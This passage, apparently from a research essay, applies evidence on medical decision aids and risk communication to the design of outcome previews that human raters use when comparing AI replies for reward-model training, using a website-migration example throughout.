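The list also has to be short, and frequency is a poor guide to what can go. With both outcomes included, B leads by 0.05. Suppose B also leaves broken images on the site in 10 more moves per 100, and that this is a tenth as bad as a late finish. Including it would take 0.01 off B's lead, which can't change the answer. Now suppose B loses the shop's email in just 1 more move per 100, but that this is 20 times as bad as a late finish. That takes off 0.20 and makes A the better reply. An outcome is safe to leave out only if its difference between the replies, multiplied by its weight, is small compared with the lead. (Several small omissions can add up, so the designer should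 check their total too.)

Time spans need the same care. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, warn that people who read "a 10% chance of developing diabetes" without a time period may assume one, such as a lifetime. A stated period can still be unfair to one option. Suppose it is Wednesday night and the preview ends on Monday night. By then, Reply A's move has had five days to go wrong, while Reply B's has had only one. If half of B's 4 long outages would happen after the preview ends, it counts only 2. A fairer preview would cover about two weeks from when the owner reads either reply, including any outage at the old host while the owner waits.

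Medical standards are less helpful for effects on other people. None of the criteria that Stacey and colleagues list covers them, which is understandable when the decision concerns the patient's own body. But an AI system's advice can easily shift harm from the user to someone else. For example, a reply might tell the owner to put a copy of the whole site, including the customer database, in a public folder so that the new host can fetch it. This would speed up the move but expose the customers' addresses. A preview with rows only for the owner would make that reply look better, and training would make it more common.

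Finally, the preview should show what happens if the owner does nothing. Doing nothing isn't always sensible, but Abhyankar and colleagues suggest that an aid can describe its consequences without recommending it. Another reason to include it in previews is that the reward model learns only the difference between two replies, so if both are worse than staying with the old host, a comparison still rewards one of them. Raters who can see the do-nothing row can flag such cases, and developers can add "stay where you are" as a third reply to compare.

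### Order

Even a complete list of outcomes has to come in some order, and a randomised trial suggests that the order can change what people think. Ubel, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases*, gave 663 women at high risk of breast cancer an aid about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent a first cancer but has side effects. They independently varied several features of the aid, including whether risks or benefits came first. Women who read about the risks first thought more favourably of the drug than those who read about the benefits first.

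A conference report on what appears to be the same trial, *Decision aid design decisions had significant impact on patients' knowledge, risk perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006), covers 623 women. Those who read about the risks after the benefits worried more about side effects and believed they were more common. Both results fit the explanation that people give more weight to what they read last.

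Ubel and colleagues found no order effect among the women who also saw their chances of getting other serious diseases, such as colon cancer. But Fagerlin and colleagues report that this context made women less interested in finding out more about tamoxifen. In a website preview, the do-nothing row gives similar context by showing how often a shop has a long outage without moving. It might also remove an order effect, but this is a guess. A small table that raters take in at a glance may have a smaller order effect to begin with.

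Designers can easily guard against order effects by randomising the order of the rows, and which reply comes first, for each rater. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B when outages come last and 50% do when completion dates come last. If outages always come last, the reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of careful advice. With random order, 55% prefer B and the gap is about 0.20. Each rater is still as susceptible to order, but the order no longer pushes every label the same way. Designers can also measure the size of the effect from the ten-point difference between the two groups.

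### Stories and single examples

A forecaster that simulates events can also produce a vivid, easy-to-follow story in which the owner starts the transfer at nine, the database fails to copy, and the shop is offline until the next afternoon. Similarly, decision aids often include patient narratives, in which people describe their own experience or how their treatment turned out.

The IPDAS Collaboration has been wary of patient narratives. Its original checklist had 74 items from 11 of its 12 subject areas. Stacey and Volk explain that it left out narratives because the evidence conflicted. They list narratives as an optional feature of a decision aid.

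*Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?* (Griffith, Fichter and colleagues, 2008) tested the effect of adding two personal statements to a 35-minute video. Both versions of the video explained that viewers first had to decide whether to be screened at all. One version also included short clips of two men: a doctor who had chosen screening for peace of mind and a researcher who had decided the small benefit wasn't worth it. The study assigned 57 people to the version with the clips and 49 to the version without, but not at random.

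| Average result | With the two stories | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Balance (1 = strongly for screening, 3 = neutral) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Clarity about benefits (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Clarity about downsides (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Overall rating (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Knowledge (0 to 3) | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The stories made the video seem slightly less one-sided but also less clear, and interest in screening didn't differ between the groups. This is weak evidence that stories are harmless, because nearly three-quarters of the participants were already up to date with screening and few had a decision to make. The video also included a story for each choice, and a preview with a single story would lack that balance.

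Matching the stories creates a different problem when the outcomes are not equally likely. One good and one bad story for each website reply would suggest that both fail half the time. A preview would need 25 stories per reply to get the proportions right for outages alone, with a long outage in two of A's stories and one of B's. Getting late finishes right as well (5 in 100 and 20 in 100) would take 100 stories per reply, and a table of counts would be much easier for the rater.

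A story is therefore a bad way to tell raters how likely an outcome is, but it can be a good way to show what the outcome is like. Under IPDAS 5.0, describing what it is like to experience the consequences is one way to meet a qualifying criterion. A narrative preview seems acceptable in two situations. The first is when the outcome is practically certain, as when a recommended television lacks the feature the customer asked for, because one story then represents nearly all the runs. In other cases, the story should come with the counts, describe an outcome that can happen under either reply, and use the same text for both. The designer should choose the story by a fixed rule, such as using the run with the median outage length, because the most dramatic run will nearly always be unusual.

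### Telling raters how to weigh the outcomes

Patients who know the chance of each outcome still have to decide which outcomes matter to them. A *values clarification exercise* helps them decide. They might rate the importance of each benefit and harm from 0 to 10, or say how much extra risk they would accept for less pain. Van Til, Peay and Osman (2026) note in *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* that IPDAS recommends including such methods in decision aids.

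It is less clear how much the exercises achieve by themselves. People in the Cochrane trials felt clearer about their values after using an aid, but the trials tested whole aids, so most of that effect may have come from the information. IPDAS 5.0 ranks an explicit exercise as enhancing, so to qualify as an aid, a tool need only either ask patients to think about what matters most to them or describe what the consequences are like.

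For raters, the equivalent is usually a written standard, which has to say whose interests matter and how to trade one outcome against another. For website advice it might read:

> Judge outcomes by how they affect the shop owner and the shop's customers, and give harm to either the same weight. A long outage is five times as bad as a late finish, or twice as bad if the owner mentions a Monday deadline. Exposing customers' personal data is worse than any delay. If the preview leaves out something important, use your own judgment and note what was missing.

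Designers will be tempted to leave the second sentence vague, with wording such as "Consider both reliability and speed." A rater who weighs outages at ten to one and another who weighs them at two to one can both claim to follow that instruction, but they will disagree about the two replies in the example.

Sometimes developers want the raters' own values, for instance when they use ratings to learn what a community prefers. A fixed weight would keep raters from applying those values, so an exercise like those for patients makes more sense. Before raters see any replies, developers can ask them how many late finishes they would accept to avoid one long outage. The answer gives a weight that developers can compare with the raters' later choices.

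### Which comparisons deserve a preview

Previews cost money to produce and take time to read, so a developer with 10,000 comparisons may want them for only some. The developer can run a small pilot to find where they help. Suppose previews raise accuracy from 60% to 80% on questions about moving a site and from 95% to 96% on questions about what technical terms mean. Adding previews to 1,000 comparisons of either kind would then correct about 200 labels in the first group and about 10 in the second.

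The best precedent for choosing cases within a group is ReQueST, which Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019). They wanted to teach an agent which situations are unsafe without letting it get into any while it learned from the user. They first trained a model of the environment on recordings of random behaviour. An algorithm then used this model to invent sequences of events, a user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the researchers trained several reward models on the labels. They repeated this cycle until the reward models converged, and the agent started acting on what those models had learned only after that.

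The algorithm searched for the hypothetical behaviour $h$ that maximised

$$J(h) + \lambda \log p(h)$$

Here $J$ measures how useful a label would be, and $p(h)$ is how plausible the behaviour is under the environment model. The search can produce sequences that make no sense to the labeller when $\lambda$ is zero, and it produces only ordinary ones when $\lambda$ is too high. Reddy and colleagues used four versions of $J$, and each has a counterpart for website advice.

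| What the search looked for | Why | Website counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | To catch behaviour that the reward models wrongly approve of | The replies that score best |
| Lowest predicted reward | To collect enough examples of unsafe behaviour | Replies that score as disastrous |
| Most disagreement among the reward models | To get labels that are likely to change the predictions | Comparisons where some models favour A and others B |
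| Greatest novelty | To cover unfamiliar ground | Shops unlike any in the labelled data |

Disagreement between reward models is different from a close call. Suppose three models put the chance that a rater prefers A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, and ReQueST's disagreement measure, the mean KL divergence of the models from that average, is about 0.25. If all three models give 0.5, the average is the same but the measure is 0. New labels should help a lot in the first case, while the second may be a toss-up.

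Inventing cases is useful because common ones often don't distinguish between raters with different values. If one website reply has fewer outages and also finishes sooner, a rater who cares mainly about outages and one who cares mainly about deadlines will choose the same reply. The original comparison does distinguish between them, because preferring B implies that an outage is more than 3.75 times as bad as a late finish. A designer could invent a second case in which waiting prevents 4 outages but causes 24 late finishes, where preferring A implies that an outage is less than 6 times as bad. Picking B in the first case and A in the second is consistent with the five-to-one standard, while a rater who picks B in both may be giving outages too much weight.

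In a simple navigation task, ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The methods Reddy and colleagues compared it with learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. Across all the tasks, including a car-racing game, ReQueST's final performance was at least twice as good as that of the alternatives. However, all the labels came from simulated users.

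Later work used people instead of simulated users, as in the 3D experiment by Rahtz and colleagues and the racing study by Kazantzidis and colleagues. In the racing study, the cases also came from a person's own driving instead of an automatic search.

One part of ReQueST needs changing before it will work for previews. Showing people the highest-scoring behaviour exposes a reward model's mistakes only if they can recognise bad behaviour. Reply C, the advice that made some owners lose their email, would score well because the forecaster missed that loss. A rater who saw it again with the same preview would probably approve it again. The top-scoring replies should therefore go to a hosting engineer, or to someone who phones real owners, while the comparisons on which the reward models disagree go to raters with previews. Both should ideally get a random sample too, because all four search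 rules depend on what the models have already learned and could miss the same mistake.

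## Writing the probabilities

After choosing the outcomes, a designer can write each forecast in at least ten common ways. "8 in 100 against 4 in 100", "50% lower" and "one outage avoided per 25 moves" all describe the same difference between the two website replies. People respond to these wordings differently, so the choice can affect raters' responses, which become training labels.

Most of the evidence comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that gathered 316 papers, published up to 2020, on presenting probabilities in health. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons between two probabilities. Part 1 covers understanding, and Part 2 covers choice and felt size, meaning how large or worrying a chance seems. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format* (Ancker, Benda and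 colleagues, 2025) does the same for single probabilities, again with felt size and choice in Part 2. The reviews record whether a format makes a chance seem larger or smaller, not whether that impression is accurate.

The reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, then graded groups of comparable findings. They called the evidence strong when credible findings nearly all agreed, weak when, for example, there was only one high-credibility finding, and insufficient when the findings conflicted or were too few. The grade doesn't measure the size of an effect, and two good findings can be enough for "strong".

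The table compares each format with the plain pair of rates in the first row, unless a cell says otherwise.

| Format | Outage forecast | Understanding | Felt size | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | 8 in 100 against 4 in 100 | Easiest for working out the difference (strong) | – | – |
| Percentages | 8% against 4% | Harder to calculate with (strong), perhaps easier to look up (weak) | Same (strong) | Unclear |
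| Absolute difference | 4 percentage points lower | No subtraction needed, but no starting risk | Unclear | Less effect than relative (strong) |
| Relative difference | 50% lower | Easier to spot the biggest effect, harder to work out the absolute one (both weak) | Larger (strong) | More effect (strong) |
| Number needed | One outage avoided per 25 moves | Fewer correct answers in one study | Unclear | Less effect (strong) |
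| 1 in X | 1 in 12.5 against 1 in 25 | Harder to calculate with (strong) | Each risk seems larger (strong) | More effect (moderate) |
| Gain frame | 92 against 96 in 100 without an outage | Perhaps harder to pick the better option (weak) | Outages seem less likely (moderate) | B's advantage has less effect (strong) |
| Words | Both "common" | Less accurate estimates | Usually larger (strong) | More effect (strong) |
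| Icon array | 8 and 4 coloured icons among 100 | Helps calculation when added to numbers (strong) | No change when added to numbers (strong) | Perhaps more effect than numbers alone (moderate) |
| Bar chart | Bars of 8 and 4 on an axis up to 100 | Helps calculation when added to numbers (strong) | Larger than with an icon array (moderate) | Same as numbers alone (moderate) |

### Absolute, relative and number-needed formats

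Three of these formats summarise the same two numbers. If $p_A = 0.08$ and $p_B = 0.04$ are the chances of a long outage, then

$$\text{absolute} = p_A - p_B = 0.04 \qquad \text{relative} = \frac{p_A - p_B}{p_A} = 0.5 \qquad \text{number needed} = \frac{1}{p_A - p_B} = 25$$

Doctors call the last of these the number needed to treat. Here it is the number of owners who would have to follow Reply B instead of Reply A for one of them to avoid a long outage.

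The relative figure leaves out the starting risk, so a rater who reads only "50% lower" can't tell whether the risk fell from 8 to 4 in 100 or from 8 to 4 in 10,000. Reply B halves the risk in both cases, but in the second the number needed would be 2,500. Suppose again that a long outage is as bad as five late finishes. The first reduction is then equivalent to avoiding 0.20 late finishes per owner, which outweighs the 0.15 that B adds. The second is equivalent to avoiding only 0.002, so A is clearly better.

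Relative figures also make it hard to weigh one outcome against another. B has 50% fewer long outages than A but 300% more late finishes (20 in 100 instead of 5). These percentages make B look much worse, although it is the better reply by the five-to-one standard. The 300% is so large mainly because few owners who follow A finish late.

In the review by Benda and colleagues, people were more willing to choose an option when they saw the relative reduction in 14 of 17 findings, and less willing when they saw the number needed to treat in 6 of 7. Relative figures may help people pick the largest of several effects, but they make it harder to work out the absolute difference. Raters need the absolute difference more when a preview compares two replies on several outcomes.

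### The statin trial

Even if a format changes people's choices, they might still choose what suits them. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) tested this in an online trial with 2,978 adults, most of them in the United States or Norway. Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower the risk of heart disease. The pills had to be taken every day and would cost them $50 a month.

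Before seeing how well statins worked, participants rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the extra money and to take a daily pill, each from 0 to 100. Carling and colleagues subtracted the ratings for the cost and the pill from the rating for heart disease, so a higher score meant more reason to take statins. Someone who rated heart disease 80, the cost 30 and the pill 20 scored 30, close to the median of 31.

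Each participant then saw one of six descriptions, chosen at random, of the same effect, a 30% cut in a ten-year risk of 6%. The second column gives each statistic's calculated value, not the trial's exact wording.

| Format | Effect of statins | Chose statins | Said they understood well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction | 30% lower | 74% | 78% |
| Absolute reduction | 1.8 percentage points lower | 51% | 73% |
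| Number needed to treat | 56 people treated to prevent one case | 55% | 76% |
| Event rates | 6% against 4.2% | 53% | 78% |
| Tablets needed | About 200,000 tablets to prevent one case | 55% | 75% |
| Natural frequencies | 60 in 1,000 against 42 in 1,000 | 52% | 86% |

The five absolute formats led to similar decisions, even though one of them gave the benefit as a number of tablets. Only the relative reduction led to different decisions. The next table shows what share of people would choose statins, according to the trial's statistical model, depending on how much reason they had to want them.

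| Score | Relative reduction | Absolute formats combined |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (lower quartile) | 66.3% | 46.4% |
| 31 (median) | 76.3% | 55.1% |
| 60 (upper quartile) | 83.5% | 62.7% |

People's values influenced their decisions in every format. But showing the relative reduction raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points whatever people's values were, which was more than the difference between the lower and upper quartiles of values. Someone with little reason to want statins who saw the relative figure was therefore more likely to take them than someone with good reason who saw an absolute one.

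To check a preview, a designer might test whether raters who care more about outages choose the careful reply more often. In the statin trial, every format would have passed a similar test, including the one that pushed everybody towards the pills. Asking people how confident they were wouldn't have revealed the push either, since confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.62).

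As with knee replacements, nobody knows how many people should take statins, so the trial can't show that 52% is right and 74% is wrong. A preview designer has an advantage because labels can be checked against a written standard, at least where the forecast covers everything relevant.

Carling and colleagues recommend natural frequencies, mainly because people said they understood them best and were most satisfied with them (41% gave a high rating, against 28% to 32% for the others). The trial didn't test what participants had actually understood. It also fell well short of its planned 750 to 800 people per group, though the main effect was large enough to be clear. The participants were unusually well educated, with 63% reporting at least 17 years of education, so schooling alone doesn't seem to protect people from the effect.

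### Gains and losses

Medical training doesn't seem to either. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* (Hagström, Gunnarsson and Rosenfeld, 2013) describes five lectures to Swedish general practitioners between 2007 and 2009, with 145 people in the audiences. The doctors used keypads to say whether they would take a drug themselves in two imagined situations.

| Imagined patient | Relative reduction in risk | Higher chance of avoiding the event |
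|---|---|---|
| Woman of 55, cardiovascular death within 10 years | "50% lower": 68% said yes (90 of 132) | "From 98% to 99%": 18% said yes (25 of 136) |
| Man of 60 with risk factors, cardiovascular event within 3 to 4 years | "33% lower": 86% said yes (55 of 64) | "From 97% to 98%": 16% said yes (10 of 62) |

The two descriptions in each row are equivalent. If the chance of avoiding death rises from 98% to 99%, the chance of dying falls from 2% to 1%, which is 50% lower.

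The gap is very large, but it is hard to say what caused it, because the second description changes two things. It replaces a relative figure with absolute ones and the bad outcome with the good one. A third question about a fall in risk "from 2% to 1%" would have separated the effects of these changes. The same doctors also answered both versions, always with the relative one first, so some may have noticed that the two were equivalent or reconsidered their answer. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that giving each doctor only one version might have been better.

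A *gain frame* describes an outcome by how often it is avoided, and a *loss frame* describes it by how often it happens. In their review, Ancker and colleagues report that the gain frame is more persuasive for a single option. People are more likely to choose a treatment if they read that 90% of patients survive than if they read that 10% die. Benda and colleagues report in their review that the loss frame is more persuasive for a difference between two options, with a fall in deaths from 10% to 5% being more attractive than a rise in survival from 90% to 95%.

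In the website advice, "96 in 100 have no long outage" can make Reply B sound safe when a rater reads it alone. Next to "92 in 100" for Reply A, it can make B's advantage look slight, because 96 is only about 4% more than 92. But long outages occur in 8 in 100 cases with A and 4 in 100 with B, so A's risk is twice B's.

The preview table in the first section mixed the two frames, showing long outages (8 against 4) as a loss and moves finished by Monday (95 against 80) as a gain. That probably tilts raters towards B, because its advantage appears as a halving and its disadvantage as a drop of about a sixth. Changing the second row to late finishes (5 against 20) would show both outcomes as losses.

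The UK's Patient Information Forum (PIF) suggests giving both frames, such as "3 people in 100 had a side effect and 97 didn't." This is easy to do in a preview, but the reviews contain too little evidence to show that it cancels the effect of framing.

### One in X, and other denominators

A chance written as 1 in X, such as "1 in 25", tends to seem larger or more worrying than the same chance in other formats. Ancker and colleagues collected 22 findings on this, and 16 showed the effect. The format's effect on choice is less certain, with two findings for it and one against.

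The effect also appears when people have money at stake. Pighin (2023) reports four online studies in which 1,039 participants received £1 and chose between losing part of it for certain and taking a chance of losing it all. They were less willing to gamble when the chance appeared as 1 in X than when it appeared as a rate with a larger numerator. This happened even when the gamble was the better choice on average, but not when it was better by a wider margin. If raters behave the same way, the format will most distort close comparisons like the website example, where B leads by only 0.05.

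The format also makes comparisons awkward. In "1 in 12.5 against 1 in 25", the smaller risk has the larger number, and half a website move is hard to picture. Rounding to "1 in 12" or "1 in 13" would change the risk from 8% to 8.3% or 7.7%.

People calculate better with rates when the denominators match, according to Ancker and colleagues. It is less clear whether the size of the denominator matters. UCLA Anderson Review describes six experiments, with more than 1,600 participants, in which bigger numbers made an uncertain event feel riskier. Some health studies found that people worried more about rare side effects when the rates were shown out of 1,000 rather than 100, but others found no difference. A designer should therefore use 100 for every outcome if possible, or 1,000 for every outcome if one is too rare to show out of 100.

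Adding decimals to a probability doesn't help. In one large study, people remembered a percentage best when it was a whole number, and extra digits made the risk seem larger. People trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place. A forecast of 8.37% also looks more accurate than 100 simulated runs can make it.

Finally, the wording of a rate has to make clear what is being counted. Trevena and colleagues object to sentences like "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because the reader can't tell which people the figure refers to. "8% chance of an outage" has the same problem, and a rater might take it to mean that the site will be down 8% of the time. A rater is less likely to misread "8 in 100 shops like this one have a long outage" that way.

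### Words instead of numbers

Words are even easier to misread. The European Commission's scale for drug side effects defines "common" as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The long outages would be "common" under both replies, so the label would hide the difference that the rater needs to see.

The Commission's terms also make risks seem larger than the numbers they stand for, as all 12 findings on its scale showed. Other terms also give people impressions that differ from the numbers, but it is hard to predict in which direction. In 8 of 10 findings, words affected what people intended to do more than numbers did.

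*Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* reports an experiment in which people who read about side effects in words alone gave higher and less accurate estimates of the chances than people who read words with numbers. The format accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy that other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial η² = 0.34). The effect was larger for low probabilities, and most outage forecasts would have low probabilities.

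Defining probability words in the rater instructions may work less well than giving numbers. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, asked 1,202 people to interpret probabilities given as words, as numbers or as both, and compared their answers with a standard scheme for what the words mean. Numbers, with or without words, produced better agreement than words alone on all three measures. People who saw numbers also distinguished better between high and low probabilities. Adding a word to a preview that already gives the number helps little.

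Evaluative labels such as "high risk" go further, because they add a judgment about the number. The evidence on them is weak, but in one high-credibility study, people reacted more strongly to a medical test result when it was called "normal" or "positive". Putting a red "high risk" label beside Reply A in a preview would come close to rating the reply for the rater.

### Icon arrays and bar charts

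An icon array for Reply A has 100 small symbols, 8 of them coloured. The array for Reply B also has 100, with 4 coloured. The uncoloured symbols matter because when a graphic leaves them out and shows just the 8 and the 4 (a *numerator-only* graphic), the difference looks larger and people are more inclined to act on it. Benda and colleagues grade the evidence for both effects as strong.

The same problem can arise by accident in a bar chart. The bars for A and B fill 80% and 40% of the height if the vertical axis stops at 10, but only 8% and 4% if it runs to 100. Charting software often picks the shorter axis by default, and one highly credible study found that people were more inclined to act after seeing bars on a shortened axis.

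| Question | Evidence from the reviews |
|---|---|
| Which makes a single risk seem larger? | Bar charts, in both findings (moderate) |
| Which is better for working out a difference? | No difference, in two findings (weak) |
| Do they change choices compared with numbers alone? | Full icon arrays may (8 findings), bar charts apparently don't (4 findings); both moderate |
| Which do people prefer for comparing two risks? | Bar charts (8 findings, strong) |

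The chart format people prefer is a poor guide to which one they understand best. In one experiment, pie charts were worse than icon arrays, bar charts and number lines for answering questions about the risks, but there is weak evidence that people prefer pie charts to bar charts.

Adding either graphic to numbers helps people calculate a difference, but all three findings behind this come from one research team, and the benefit may be limited to people who are good at reading graphs. Ancker and colleagues conclude from ten findings that adding a full icon array to rates doesn't change how large a risk seems, but replacing the numbers with an array seems to make a risk feel smaller. They grade the evidence for both results as strong, though only 7 of the 12 findings on replacement show the effect, which looks more like moderate evidence by their own rules.

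People find icon arrays easier to understand than written frequencies. In *Too Worried to Judge*, they rated the difficulty of understanding figures about breast cancer at 3.04 on average with icons and 4.07 with written frequencies. For hypertension, the averages were 2.89 and 3.65. However, Tiede (2023) concludes that graphics may require more mental effort than numbers, even though they have often led to better understanding. That effort could add up for raters. A patient looks at one or two arrays, while a rater with 200 comparisons, two replies per comparison and two outcomes per reply would face 800.

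Several design details matter less. People judged probabilities to be equally large whether the icons were blocks or human figures, though they remembered the numbers better with figures. Scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them had no consistent effect on how large a probability seemed, and combining several outcomes in one array instead of giving each its own had no effect. For the website, separate arrays are safer, because one move can both have a long outage and finish late, and a single array would have to give that move two colours.

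### Animation and interaction

An on-screen preview could let raters replay the 100 runs one by one, or change the shop's details and see how the counts change. There is little evidence so far that this helps. Ancker and colleagues reviewed seven findings on interactive graphics and concluded, with moderate evidence, that interaction doesn't change how large a risk seems. Four findings on intentions also showed no effect, but the interactive features varied so much, from drawing a bar chart to choosing the colour of an avatar, that the reviewers drew no conclusion.

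Some features may have unwanted effects. In one study, drawing a bar chart made the probability seem smaller, and in another, a personalised avatar slightly strengthened people's feelings about the risk. The review by Benda and colleagues includes only one study of whether animation helps people understand differences. That study found no benefit but was too small to rule one out. Interaction also creates a problem specific to labelling, since raters who explore different scenarios will have seen different evidence when they choose. Static previews are safer until someone shows that animation or interaction helps.

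### Agreement with the 2021 recommendations

The IPDAS Collaboration's latest detailed advice on probabilities is in two 2021 papers, *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues) and *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* (Trevena, Bonner, Okan and colleagues). The papers reviewed only selected topics because the literature had grown so large, as Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) note in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*.

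Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025), in *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities*, checked 35 recommendations from these papers against the project's 1,119 findings and found no contradictions. Strong evidence supports using graphics that show the whole group, keeping denominators the same, and avoiding verbal terms, "1 in X" and relative risks where they would exaggerate an effect. Both sides also agree that no single format is best for every purpose.

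The agreement between the 2021 advice and the reviews is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zikmund-Fisher helped write both. But the underlying experiments come from many research groups, and results such as the 14 of 17 findings on relative reductions don't depend much on who counts them.

The evidence is weaker for the advice on evaluative labels and on putting numbers in context. For example, adding the average person's risk changed how people saw their own in only 7 of 15 findings, and not always in the same direction. A row showing what happens if the shop owner does nothing gives similar context, so its effect on how large a probability feels is hard to predict. The row is still worth including for the reasons in the previous section. Both projects also call for more research on interactive formats and on showing uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't say whether any format for showing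 differences between probabilities affects trust.

None of these studies tested people who rate AI outputs. Most participants read one or two risks, and nobody knows whether the effects fade, persist or grow by a rater's two-hundredth comparison.

### A default format for rater previews

For the website example, a reasonable default looks like this:

**Out of 100 shops like this one, in the two weeks after the owner reads the reply**

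| | Reply A | Reply B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long outage | 8 (92 without) | 4 (96 without) | 4 fewer with B |
| Finished after Monday | 5 (95 on time) | 20 (80 on time) | 15 more with B |

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| Counts out of 100, with the same denominator in every row | People calculate best with matching rates, and the counts include the starting risk |
| The group and period in the heading | Raters can see what the 100 refers to |
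| The difference already worked out | Raters don't have to subtract, and the step is the same in every comparison |
| Every row counts the bad outcome, with the good one in brackets | Neither reply gains from a change of frame between rows |
| Whole numbers | They are easier to remember and don't exaggerate the forecast's precision |
| No relative figures, 1 in X or verbal labels | All three can make an effect or a risk seem larger |
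| Icon arrays only if a pilot shows that raters misread the counts, and then with all 100 icons | They help with calculation, which the table has already done, and they may influence choices |

Whether to include the arrays from the start is a judgment call, and a developer whose raters have little experience with numbers might reasonably do so. The difference column has a small drawback, because people were sometimes less worried about a risk when they also saw the arithmetic difference. That drawback seems worth accepting to spare raters the subtraction.

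Guides to persuasive health communication include some formats that this table omits. Benda and colleagues list four things that make people more willing to act: relative differences, numerator-only graphics, anecdotes, and information about what others chose. A vaccination campaign can use all four, because its organisers already know what they want people to do. A developer collecting judgments needs raters precisely because they don't know in advance which option people should choose. Telling raters that "most raters preferred B" would produce more votes for B without telling anyone more about websites.

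Training would then magnify the effect of the format. If raters responded to the website forecast as people did to the statin figures, 52 in 100 would choose Reply B when shown counts and 74 in 100 when shown a relative reduction. The reward model would learn a reward gap of $\ln(52/48)$, or 0.08, from the first group and $\ln(74/26)$, or 1.05, from the second. At $\tau = 0.2$, a system that initially wrote both replies equally often would, after training, write B about 1.5 times as often as A in the first case and nearly 190 times as often in the second.

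## Showing chance and uncertainty

The default table gives each outcome as a count out of 100. A designer could instead show one simulated future, such as a short account of an owner who moves the site tonight and has no working shop until noon. Simulating one future takes less computation than simulating many, and one is enough when the outcome is practically certain. When the outcome depends on chance, raters who see a single future may reward advice for a lucky result rather than for its quality.

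### Outcome bias

*Outcome bias* means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could have known. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man of 55 has a heart operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. When his physician made the decision, students rated it 0.85 on average if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the patient died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points.

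The students knew the odds, so they could learn nothing from the outcome about whether operating was sensible. When Baron and Hershey afterwards asked eight of them whether outcomes should count, seven said no, though all seven had shown outcome bias themselves.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The page *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* in FORRT's catalogue of repeated studies lists only this replication. The last column gives the difference, measured in standard deviations (*d*).

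| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Participants had to answer a question about the 8% death rate correctly before they could rate the decision, so printing the odds beside a single simulated future is unlikely to prevent outcome bias. Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count, so rater instructions need to explain why it shouldn't. An explanation may not be enough, since the 44 people who already thought the outcome shouldn't count still gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96).

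Neither study included people who rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it isn't clear how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them. Damnjanović, Ilić and colleagues added such a rating as a baseline in *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context*. A preview designer can get the same kind of baseline from raters who see no preview.

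A preview shows what happens under both replies, and another of Baron and Hershey's experiments suggests that both outcomes will affect the rating. People rated choices between options such as a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300, on a scale from −30 to 30. Choosing the gamble was rated 9.9 points higher when it paid off than when it failed. Turning it down was rated 5.0 points higher if the gamble would have lost than if it would have won. A rater who sees the hasty website move fail may therefore think better of the careful reply, however the careful reply turned out.

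Baron and Hershey suggest that people who know an outcome pay more attention to the arguments that fit it, so a death in surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger objection to operating. They found this effect for physicians' decisions about surgery, but not for patients' decisions or for medical tests. If they are right, a vivid account of the shop being down for a night would make raters give outages too much weight.

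They also point out that an outcome is evidence when the judge doesn't know the odds. A rater who sees one future and no counts is in that position, but the evidence is weak. Suppose the rater knows that one reply carries an 8% risk of a long outage and the other 4%, but doesn't know which is which. If Reply A's run has an outage and Reply B's doesn't, the rater should become 68% confident that B is the safer reply. Most pairs of runs contain no outage, so they don't help the rater work out which reply is safer.

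### One simulated run or many

With one run of each reply, and ties split evenly, the reply with fewer outages wins only 52% of the time:

$$0.08 \times 0.96 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.08 \times 0.04 + 0.92 \times 0.96) = 0.52$$

With 100 runs of each, B has fewer long outages about 85% of the time, more about 9% of the time and the same number about 6% of the time. Counting half of the ties in B's favor gives 88%.

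Single runs mislead raters more when the outcomes differ in importance. Suppose again that a long outage counts as much as five late finishes, which makes B better by 0.05 per owner, and that outages and late finishes occur independently. The table shows how often raters would favor B if they applied this weighting perfectly to the runs they see.

| Runs of each reply | B ahead, with ties split |
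|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 100 | 61% |
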